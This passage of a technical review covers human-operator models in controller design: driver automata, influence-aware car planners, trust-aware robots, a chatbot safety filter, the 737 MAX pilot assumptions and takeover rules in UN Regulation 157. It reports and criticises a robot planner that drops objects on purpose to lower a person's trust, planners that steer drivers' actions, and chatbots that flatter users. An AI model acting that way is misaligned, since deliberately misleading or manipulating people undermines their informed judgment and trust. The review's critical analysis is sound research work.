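Δa = k₁ · Δthw + k₂ · (thw − thw_follow) · Δt

where *thw* is the headway, thw_follow the headway the driver prefers, and Δt the time since the last decision. The first term responds to a gap that is growing or shrinking, and the second pulls the driver back towards the preferred headway. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the driver reacts to each. This rule comes from an existing driver model that researchers had validated, although Hajnorouzi and colleagues modified it.

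ACT-R is too complicated for a synthesis program to use directly. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski had translated parts of it into a form that model checkers can read, but Hajnorouzi and colleagues judge that current synthesis software could not handle a full driver model in that form. They instead gave the simulated driver a series of inputs and recorded its decisions and the rules it applied to reach them. From these records they learned a small automaton, a set of states with a fixed response to each input, that gives the same answers as the simulated driver.

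The learning program uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It presents the driver with sequences of headways, each rounded to one of four levels, and records the responses. These entries come from the published table:

| Previous headway level | Current headway level | Chosen acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the headway is at level 1, the driver brakes hard if it was previously at level 2, but does nothing if it was already at level 1, so the automaton needs a different state for each history. If two histories lead to the same responses whatever comes next, L* merges them into one state. It then tests the finished automaton against the simulated driver with random sequences and uses any disagreement to add states. The final automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, with one transition for each combination of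 state and headway level.

Random testing may miss disagreements, and the automaton also leaves out the driver's variability. ACT-R can produce different decisions in the same situation, but the learned automaton always gives the same response to the same history. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest learning automata with several possible responses or with probabilities. Without probabilities, the model cannot support a statement such as "the driver brakes in time with probability 0.95".

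### Computing when to advise and when to brake

The automaton models the driver in a game between the controller and everything it does not control, including the driver, the car ahead and errors in the measured headway. The controller can leave the driver alone, give a hint that makes the driver check the headway again, or override the driver and brake.

The game solver UPPAAL looks for a strategy that keeps the car from hitting the one ahead before it reaches its destination. Such a solver works backwards. It marks every collision state as lost, then keeps marking states from which the controller cannot avoid reaching a lost state until it finds no more. If the starting state remains unmarked, the controller can avoid a collision by always moving to another unmarked state.

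In this case it could win. The resulting controller predicts the headway and the time to collision one or two steps ahead. It gives a hint when either falls below a warning level, and brakes when either falls below a lower limit. Braking forces the acceleration to between −3 and −1, whatever the driver has chosen.

The published excerpt from a simulation does not fully match this description. In three of its rows the car is supposed to follow the driver's choices, but in two of those it accelerates at 1 while the driver has chosen −2 or 0. The columns may come from slightly different moments. If not, the controller changed the driver's commands when it should not have.

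Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska synthesised driver assistance systems from an ACT-R driver model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues later used ACT-R in the same way and added a procedure for what to do when synthesis fails.

### Revising the driver model and the car together

If the solver finds no safe strategy, the designer can give the controller more information about the driver or more actions. Hajnorouzi and colleagues treat these options as connected, because a controller may need only to give an inattentive driver a hint if it detects the inattention early, but has to brake if it detects it late.

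Suppose a car is closing in on a slower one at 5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². Braking to the slower car's speed takes 5²/(2 × 3) = 4.2 m of the gap. An attentive driver starts to brake 1 s after a hint, so needs 9.2 m in total. An inattentive driver takes 2.5 s to start and needs 16.7 m. The specification also forbids disturbing attentive drivers when the gap is more than 12 m. If the controller can only give hints and cannot tell the two drivers apart, no strategy works, because an inattentive driver needs the hint at a gap of at least 16.7 m, where disturbing an attentive driver is forbidden.

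The designer can solve this in two ways. One is to add a camera that tracks the driver's gaze and split the driver model into attentive and inattentive states, so that the controller can give inattentive drivers an early hint. The other is to let the controller brake. It can then give every driver a hint at 12 m and brake if the driver has not responded by the time the gap shrinks to 5 m. The designer can compare the cost and reliability of a camera with those of automatic braking before building either.

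If synthesis succeeds, the designer tests the controller with the full ACT-R model in place of the small automaton. If the car breaks the specification, the automaton omits something important, and the learning program uses the failed run to improve it. The designer then computes a new controller and tests again.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe this loop but did not run it in their driving study. They cannot guarantee that it would finish, and suggest stopping when the results no longer change much. Their example shows that the learning program and the game solver can work together, but includes no case where revising the driver model rescued a failed design.

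The loop would also leave any differences between the simulated driver and real drivers uncorrected, because it only compares the automaton with the simulated driver. The study had no human participants. If real drivers ignore hints that the ACT-R driver always obeys, every round of the loop could succeed and the car would still rely on a response that does not come. Hajnorouzi and colleagues call for tests with people for this reason.

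A language model could replace ACT-R as the simulated person, but the designer would still need to check its answers against recorded behaviour. Because the model may answer the same question differently each time, the designer would also need a learning method that allows for random variation. Using a language model to translate an operator's instructions into a specification is a different task, because an instruction such as "avoid the bridge" states what the operator wants, but not how likely the operator is to notice a warning or take over in time.

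## Operators who change in response to the controller, from 2016

A new controller may change how people behave, and a model built from earlier records then no longer fits the people it came from.

This can mislead even a careful designer. In the emergency handover example, handing over met the specification only if the operator averted the accident with a probability *p* of at least 0.95, while a safe stop had an accident risk of 0.0008 per mission. Suppose operators improve with practice, so that

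p = 0.90 + 0.08h

where *h* is the share of emergencies that the machine hands over. (The formula ignores fatigue from too many requests.) One designer starts with a machine that always stops, tests its operators and finds *p* = 0.90. Handing over would carry a risk of 0.0020, so the designer keeps the safe stop. Another designer starts with a machine that always hands over, finds *p* = 0.98 and a risk of 0.0004, and keeps handing over.

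Both designers measured correctly, and each result supports the controller they already had. But the second machine has half the risk and completes nearly all the missions that the first one abandons. More data would not help the first designer, because that machine's operators do avert only 90% of accidents. Adjusting confidence in the model, as Fisac and colleagues do, would not help either, because the model already fits. The first designer needs to know how *p* depends on *h*.

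### Planning through another driver's response

Around 2016, self-driving cars typically predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) argues that this makes the cars defensive and hard for other people to understand. A car that waits for a gap in heavy traffic may wait a long time, although a driver in the next lane might well make room if the car began to move over.

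Their planner therefore solves one optimisation problem inside another:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here *x* is the current situation, u_R is the car's plan and u_H is the driver's actions. The rewards R_R and R_H score the outcome for the car and for the driver. The second line gives the driver's predicted best response to any plan the car might choose. The first line gives the plan with the highest reward for the car, given that response.

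A simplified case has only two speeds. The automated car drives ahead at speed *r*, and a person follows at speed *h*. The person would like to drive at 30 m/s but also to match the car ahead:

R_H = −(h − 30)² − (h − r)²

The best response is h = (30 + r)/2, so the person slows by half as much as the car does. The car would also like to drive at 30 m/s, but its designer wants the person to slow to 20:

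R_R = −(r − 30)² − (h − 20)²

If the car plans without considering its influence on the person, both drive at 30 m/s and the score is −100. If it takes the person's response into account, it slows to 26 m/s, the person responds by slowing to 28 m/s, and the score rises to −80.

On a real road, the plan is a series of steering and acceleration commands, and no simple formula gives the response. The software instead calculates how the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan changes slightly:

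du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In the example with two speeds, this gives −(1/−4) · 2 = 1/2, as expected. The software uses this rate to improve the plan step by step.

Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver can guess the car's plan for the next few moments and responds to it. An overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes this as a leader-follower game, with the car as leader. The car carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again. A more complete model would have the driver and the car reason about each other, but Sadigh and colleagues avoid this because it takes too long to compute and because people rarely reason that way in traffic.

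The driver's reward combines features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. Sadigh and colleagues learned the features' weights from one person's driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, the same method used for the wheelchair.

They then tested the planner on ten other drivers, also in a simulator. In one condition, the car only tried to drive fast and avoid collisions. In the other, it also received a reward for a particular effect on the person:

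| Effect that earned the reward | What the car did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| The person slows down | Merged in front of them | They drove more slowly |
| The person moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | They moved towards the free lane |
| The person crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | They went first more often |

All three effects were statistically significant. The optimisation found the merging, lane-blocking and backing-up manoeuvres without anyone programming them. Although the model came from a different driver, the people's movements changed in the intended direction, but they did not match the predictions exactly. The study gives less reason to expect the same responses from people who meet such cars every day. Someone who has learned that an automated car always stops in time may no longer brake when it merges.

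### Probing a driver before relying on them

One set of weights cannot describe every driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) let the car estimate the other driver's weights on the road, including whether the driver is paying attention. The car may act partly to find this out. Its reward becomes

r_R + λ · (H(b) − H(b′))

where *b* and *b′* are its beliefs about the driver before and after a move, H measures how uncertain a belief is, and λ sets how much the car values information.

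Suppose an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 when the car edges towards their lane, and a distracted driver with probability 0.2. If the car starts with a probability of 50% that the driver is attentive, its estimate rises to 82% if the driver brakes and falls to 11% if they don't. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on, so the estimate barely changes.

Eight people tested this method in a driving simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified whether they were paying attention more accurately when it probed them than when it only observed them. Probing is most dangerous with the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, so the car's reward still includes a penalty for getting too close.

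The model assumes that the car's actions don't change the driver's weights, so a distracted driver stays distracted however often the car edges over. Planners that track trust don't make this assumption.

### Trust as a hidden state

A machine cannot read trust directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such cases by adding to an MDP a set of observations *o* and the probability δ(o | s′, a) of each observation after action *a* has led to state *s′*. Since the machine doesn't know the state, it keeps a belief *b*, which gives every state a probability, and updates it after each step:

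b′(s′) ∝ δ(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum predicts the system's new state from the MDP's transition probabilities T, and δ corrects the prediction using the machine's observation. A strategy for a POMDP picks an action for every belief. An action can therefore be worthwhile because it earns a reward, reveals the hidden state or changes that state.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, applied this to a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team scores points as follows:

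| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the task to people online and used the answers of 222 of them. Participants decided at each step whether to step in, watched what happened and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The model predicts the next trust level θ′ from the current level θ as

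θ′ = αθ + β + random error

with separate values of α and β for each outcome, such as "the robot succeeded with the can". Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. When people stepped in, it stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Trust determines the person's belief *c* that the robot will succeed, and the probability of letting it continue is

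P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = c · (points for success) + (1 − c) · (points for failure)

Three illustrative values of *c* show why the order of the objects matters:

| Person's belief that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The fitted model links trust to a separate belief for each object. A person with little trust in the robot will often let it take a bottle but rarely the glass. A robot that starts with the bottles can therefore build trust at little risk before it takes the glass.

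### Tests of the table-clearing robot

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignores trust. The one that ignores trust took the objects in descending order of value, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust planner took the bottles first and the glass last. The robot always succeeded unless someone stepped in. It inferred trust without seeing the participants' ratings.

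| Test | Participants | Fewer interventions on the can | Fewer interventions on the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with videos | 201 | 54% | 31% |
| In person, with a real robot | 20 | 100% | 71% |

Teams using the trust planner also scored significantly more points in both tests. These tests measured what people did while working with the computed plan, which most tests of operator models do not.

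The results provide less evidence about the trust model itself. The change in average trust over time did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success has an especially large effect on trust, so people who did let the robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. They did not test a simple rule such as "start with the safest object", which would have produced much the same order without any model of trust.

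The model also fitted the original data only slightly better than one without trust, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of −153.37 compared with −156.40. The trust model gains about three units but has at least three more parameters, so a standard correction for model size, such as the Akaike criterion, would leave almost no advantage.

### Failing on purpose

Trust can be harmful when the robot is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The planner now started with the glass, because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to step in then.

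The researchers then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and reduced the value of a bottle to 0.3. The robot began with the can. If the person stepped in, the planner inferred that trust was already low, and the robot went on to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to make the person more likely to take over when it reached for the glass.

The can is a sensible first test of trust. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two values of the person's belief in success, 0.60 and 0.90. Under the illustrative percentages, the probability of the higher value rises to only 52% if the person lets the robot take a bottle, compared with 67% for the can and 86% for the glass. But testing trust with the glass risks breaking it.

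Deliberate failure is worthwhile if the glass is valuable enough compared with the bottles. Dropping all three bottles loses 0.9 points, so it must raise the chance that the person takes the glass by more than 0.9/7.8, or about 12 percentage points. With the original value of one point per bottle, the increase would have to exceed 38 percentage points.

This strategy averaged −1.36 points and one that tried to maximise trust averaged −1.65, over 10,000 simulated runs each. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with the best strategy that never fails on purpose, so the figures do not show how much the deliberate failures contributed.

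Chen and colleagues also did not test it on people. The model assumes that people judge the robot by its ability and never suspect it of deceiving them. Anyone who found out that the robot drops bottles on purpose would have reason to interpret all its later failures differently, and the learned values of α and β would no longer apply. A spoken warning about the glass would avoid this problem, but Chen and colleagues used failures because their robot arm cannot speak.

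### Choosing a route that keeps the driver's trust

Sheng, Feng and colleagues applied the same kind of model to automated cars in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*. The car chooses a route on which it may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. At each incident, the driver decides whether to take over.

One hundred people online each watched videos of nine incidents, decided whether they would take over, and rated their trust. Here, including trust greatly improved the model's fit, raising the log-likelihood from −446.83 to −359.37. But in both studies, the researchers compared the models on the same data they had used to fit them.

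The planner with the trust model and the planner without it chose different routes:

| Planner | First stretch | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trust | Truck | Empty road | Obstacle | Pedestrian |
| Without trust | Pedestrian | Empty road | Obstacle | Truck |

Both routes have the same incidents, but the trust planner puts the easiest first. Twenty-two people drove in a motion simulator, eleven on each route. Those on the trust planner's route took over less often, which gave them significantly higher scores, and they mostly rated the drive more favourably. Average trust still fell on this route after the obstacle and again after the pedestrian, although the car handled both correctly.

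The comparison favours the trust planner because the order of the incidents makes no difference in the model without trust. The two routes are equally good in that model, so its planner could equally have picked the other one. The experiment is good evidence that order matters to drivers, but weaker evidence that a planner needs a POMDP to find a good order.

The reward also makes a poor safety specification. Handling a pedestrian correctly earns 3 points, failing costs 9 and a takeover scores 0. If the car succeeds with probability *s*, leaving the pedestrian to the car is worth

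3s − 9(1 − s) = 12s − 9

This is positive whenever *s* is above 0.75. The planner would therefore prefer the driver not to intervene even if the car failed with one pedestrian in five. This preference did no harm in the experiment, where the car always succeeded, but a designer of a real car would need to bound the probability of an accident separately.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a POMDP model of trust with specifications in distribution temporal logic. This logic can state requirements about the machine's belief, for example that the probability it assigns to the person's trust being above 4 must always be at least 0.9. Such a guarantee applies to the person's actual trust only if the trust model is accurate.

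### Steering the person

A machine that can predict how people will respond can also choose its actions to produce a particular response. In the equations of Sadigh and colleagues, the driver's reward R_H is used only to predict the driver. The car maximizes its own reward, R_R, no matter how bad the result is for the driver. In the example with two speeds, the driver's score falls from 0 to −8 because the car chooses to slow down.

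Researchers saw the problem early. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses the method to improve traffic flow, acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver's actions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars are becoming more aggressive as their planners draw on game theory, and proposes making courtesy part of the plan. It also reports that courtesy helps explain human driving in recordings of real traffic.

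One simple form of courtesy is to subtract the driver's loss from the car's reward. If this loss has a weight of 2.5, the car with two speeds slows only to 28 m/s. The driver then slows to 29 m/s, and their loss falls from 8 to 2. This protects drivers only to the extent that R_H includes what they care about.

The table-clearing robot raises a more serious concern because it changes what a person believes. A driver who brakes for a merging car can see why, but a person who watches the robot drop a bottle on purpose gets a false idea of how it handles bottles, along with a more accurate idea of how it will handle the glass. The model cannot represent this difference because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

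*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), from DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for caution about human models more generally. It discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, and uses "human models" to mean any models of people's preferences, approval, thinking or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant want researchers to put more effort into systems that work well without such models, alongside work on systems that use them, and they accept that avoiding human models seems difficult.

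One argument for such systems is that people can check their work more independently. An engineer's approval of a bridge design is stronger evidence that the design is sound if the program that produced it used only loads and material strengths. A program that has also learned what engineers approve of, and optimises for that, may find a design that merely looks sound.

This option is realistic for bridges, but much less so for a car that may need its driver to take over. The main reply to the objection is that a controller still influences people when the model of them is left out. As Sadigh and colleagues point out, a car affects other drivers whether or not its controller accounts for this. The table-clearing robot whose model left out trust still affected people, who stepped in more often when it reached for the glass first. The designer of the machine that always stopped in an emergency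 never learned that it kept its operators at 90%.

The reply is correct but does not fully answer the objection. Without a human model, a planner may influence people badly by accident, but with one it searches for the actions that influence them most effectively. A designer can keep the model and limit this search. In experiments with people, Chen and colleagues gave the robot no option to fail deliberately, so it could gain trust only by doing things it was able to do. The designer can also use the model to check how a finished plan would change the operator's trust and whether that trust would match the machine's reliability.

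### A safety game between an AI system and its user

Bajcsy and Fisac propose to analyse the whole feedback loop between an AI system, such as a chatbot, and its user. They model the world, the AI system and the user as each having a state that changes as they interact. The user's state includes beliefs and intentions, which the AI system's outputs can alter. The AI system has no direct access to this state, so the analysis uses the system's internal representation of the situation, *z*.

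The designer specifies a set of failures, such as injury or financial ruin, and a margin ℓ(z) that is negative whenever the situation, as far as the AI system can tell, may be a failure. The designer also sets a bound on behaviour, which lists everything the person might plausibly do in each situation. The value of a situation is then

V(z) = max over AI strategies, min over human behaviour within the bound, of the lowest ℓ reached at any time

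If V(z) is at least zero, the machine has a strategy that avoids failure whatever the person does within the bound. This is a worst-case game, like the drone-operator game in Feng and colleagues' 2015 study, but here the machine's actions can also change the person.

In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The reply "take a bowl" seems harmless, but the child may take a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. Whether the reply is safe depends on the bound on the child's behavior. If the child always waits for the next instruction, the chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of. If the child might go straight to the microwave, the chatbot has no later chance to prevent the accident, so it has to specify a microwave-safe bowl now.

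Always playing this game would make the chatbot safe but not very useful, so Bajcsy and Fisac suggest a safety filter with three parts. The first is a fallback strategy designed only to avoid failure. The second is a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the chatbot's intended output. The third replaces that output with a safe one if the fallback would not work. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the system never enters a failure state if the fallback is safe at the start, the person stays within the bound, and the monitor's predictions are right. The theorem holds for any chatbot behind the filter, including one trained without regard to safety.

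The theorem covers only failures that the AI system can recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot may not notice the psychological effect of an insulting remark. The proof could then hold while the user suffers the kind of harm the designer wanted to exclude. Bajcsy and Fisac asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, about the microwave and found that it could identify some hazards from text and pictures, but they call this anecdotal evidence. When they wrote, engineers had used safety filters only on physical systems such as robots. Since the parts of a chatbot's filter would be machine-learned, they expect statistical assurances rather than firm guarantees for the foreseeable future.

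Bajcsy and Fisac also discuss manipulation. Better models of the feedback loop could help someone build a system that exploits its users, and chatbots already tend to win approval by flattering people. They consider their filter harder to misuse because it treats all plausible responses alike, without estimating which is most likely. This is a fair point about the filter, but the chatbot behind it may still have learned which replies make people return. The filter would stop this only if the designer had listed manipulation as a failure and the monitor could detect it.

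The bound on behaviour must also hold as the user changes. A new user may check a chatbot's instructions before following them, but after a year of good advice the same user may follow them without checking, and an accident that the user would once have prevented could then happen. The formulation allows for this because the bound depends on *z* and can widen as the AI system learns about the user, but the designer still needs data on how people's caution changes over months of use.

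## Operator assumptions in aircraft and vehicle safety rules, from 2018

Regulators have to decide whether an aircraft or a car is safe before anyone has months of data on how its users behave, so their rules contain operator models. Most of these models, such as a fixed response time or an assumption that a trained person will recognise and correct a fault, are far simpler than those in the research literature. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that errors in such assumptions can contribute to fatal accidents.

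### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was already high. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's risk assessment of this software. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a high reading from a single angle sensor was enough to activate MCAS during manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

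Aircraft makers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training the crew needs. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which meant that it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. This classification relied on four assumptions about the pilots:

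- They readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
- They need no exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The assumption of immediate action matched flight-test guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The list does not give "immediate" as a number of seconds. It also makes no allowance for a pilot who responds late or picks the wrong procedure, which is equivalent to setting *p* to 1 in the emergency handover example.

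Boeing tested the failure with pilots in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots felt heavier controls, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. But the testers did not simulate the cause, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off other warnings. The pilots therefore had to solve only one of the several problems an airline crew would face.

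### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. Later in the flight, it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, which they countered only partly. All 189 people on board died.

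On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. After countering MCAS several times, they noticed the pattern, and the captain cut off the electric trim with two switches. He turned it back on, the problem returned, and he cut it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about twelve seconds after it began, and corrected only part of it. The crew later used the cutout switches, as the procedure prescribes, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests electric trim was back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

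The three crews each responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which was the task of the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Comparing the assumptions behind the design with what happened therefore does not establish what the pilots should have done.

Three flights are too few to estimate *p* precisely, because one safe landing in three gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. The outcomes are still hard to reconcile with a *p* close to 1. If each crew had a 99% chance of coping, and these were the only three crews to meet the fault, the chance of two or more failing would be about 3 in 10,000.

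Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. These better instructions did not prevent a second crash four months later.

### Pilot response in US law and FAA rules

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and every other maker of large airliners to consider all the alerts that can accompany a failure whenever a safety assessment assumes that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, write those methods into its rules, and require displays that show pilots what to deal with first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

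Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the Act, the FAA may not certify a new or changed transport airplane unless the applicant has used "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The applicant must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus on pilot response times. The prohibition takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under another section of the Act.

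The law also leaves open which pilot the assumptions should describe. Suppose that pilots in a realistic simulator take 5 seconds on average to respond to a fault, but one in twenty takes more than 15. Either figure would be a realistic assumption, but a design that is safe only if the pilot responds within 8 seconds would pass if the average were used and fail if the 15-second figure were used.

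In February 2021, the FAA (2021) was starting a review of the literature on how fast pilots respond to alerts. Separately, a committee recommended that safety assessments use multiple failure modes and the skills crews can be expected to have, and that the results be checked against feedback from airlines. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policies and industry standards on the human-machine interface. A later rule (FAA, 2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, is intended to make the requirements for system safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent.

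The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) also reviewed the post-accident recommendations, and its twelve topics include flightcrew assumptions, pilot response time and "representative pilots". In tests of pilot response, the choice of pilots matters as much as the choice of fault, because a manufacturer's test pilot who is rested and expecting a failure will probably respond faster than an airline pilot at the end of a long day.

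### Ten seconds to take over a car

Road rules specify a time in seconds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h. It applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do other things but must take over when the car signals.

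The car has to strengthen its request within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and must turn on its hazard lights. The driver can take over at any point during the stop. For a car that keeps a speed of 130 km/h until it starts to brake, the sequence is:

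| Time since the request | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car asks the driver to take over | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest time for a stronger warning | 144 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the stop | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is stationary | 524 m |

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or heavy rain, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, and keep driving safely in the meantime. After a severe failure it may begin stopping at once, so the driver may not get the ten seconds.

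The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it must ask them to take over. A driver who falls asleep just after the last confirmation could therefore be asleep for up to 45 seconds before the car asks them to take over, and up to 55 seconds before it starts to stop.

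The regulation's operator model is more cautious than the one behind the 737 MAX, because it allows for a driver who never responds. It also removes a weakness in Li and colleagues' method, whose guarantee depended on the driver always taking over within the response time *T*. Under the regulation, if the driver is late, the car stays in control and stops.

The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* notes that a vehicle stopping in its lane endangers those approaching from behind. It proposes making drivers legally responsible for responding to the request to take over. This may keep some drivers from ignoring the request, but it will not help those who have fainted or who try to respond but need 15 seconds.

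### Measured takeover times

Some drivers do need that long. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading than when they had been watching the road. Nothing dangerous was happening and nobody had told them to hurry, so many of the slow drivers could probably have been faster. But a routine request before a motorway exit comes under the same conditions, and the slowest driver would have resumed control over 15 seconds after the car was allowed to start braking.

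An average hides this. Suppose the typical (median) takeover time is 4.5 seconds, less than half of what the regulation allows, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times with a long tail of slow ones. The share of late responses then depends almost entirely on the spread:

| Range covering the middle two thirds of responses | Responses later than 10 s |
|---|---|
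| 3.5 to 5.9 s | 0.1% |
| 2.8 to 7.2 s | 4.5% |
| 2.3 to 9.0 s | 12% |

A driver who needs 12 seconds to take over at 130 km/h gets control of a car that has already slowed to about 100 km/h in moving traffic. Even a driver who meets the regulation's time limit may not be ready, because the limit covers only the time until the driver switches the system off, and understanding the traffic can take longer than grabbing the wheel.

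### The careful driver as a yardstick

Regulation 157 also contains driver models for determining which collisions an automated car must avoid. These are the collisions that a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided. An annex describes two simulated drivers for this purpose, and the main text says that manufacturers may take them as guidance.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
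| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | No separate delay |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | 6 m/s² |
| Gentle braking beforehand | No | Yes, up to 4 m/s² |

If another car cuts in, Model 1 begins to evaluate the risk once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Model 2 continuously compares the gap with the distance needed to brake, and can slow down gently before the situation becomes urgent.

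Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves in front of it. The gap closes at 5.6 m/s. Under Model 1, the gap shrinks by 6.4 m before braking starts and by another 3.6 m during braking, so avoiding a collision requires a gap of about 10 m. If the gap is larger than that when the other car starts to move over, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it.

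Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds in all, near the fast end of the 1 to 2.5 seconds that Li and colleagues cite for real drivers. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would need 17.5 m. Using this slower driver as the standard would excuse every collision by the automated car at gaps between 10 and 17.5 m.

Simulating a fast driver therefore makes this rule stricter, whereas assuming one in a takeover rule makes that rule more lenient, so no single "realistic" reaction time suits both. The regulator has good reason to use a better-than-average driver as the benchmark, and under the annex, automated cars are even expected to avoid some collisions that the simulated drivers cannot. A takeover rule has to work for the people who will sit in the car, including those who react slowly.

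These values seem not to have changed since. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks the regulation, summarizes four later supplements. The summaries cover amendments on topics such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, but mention none to the takeover time or the simulated drivers.

### Newer UN rules on automated driving

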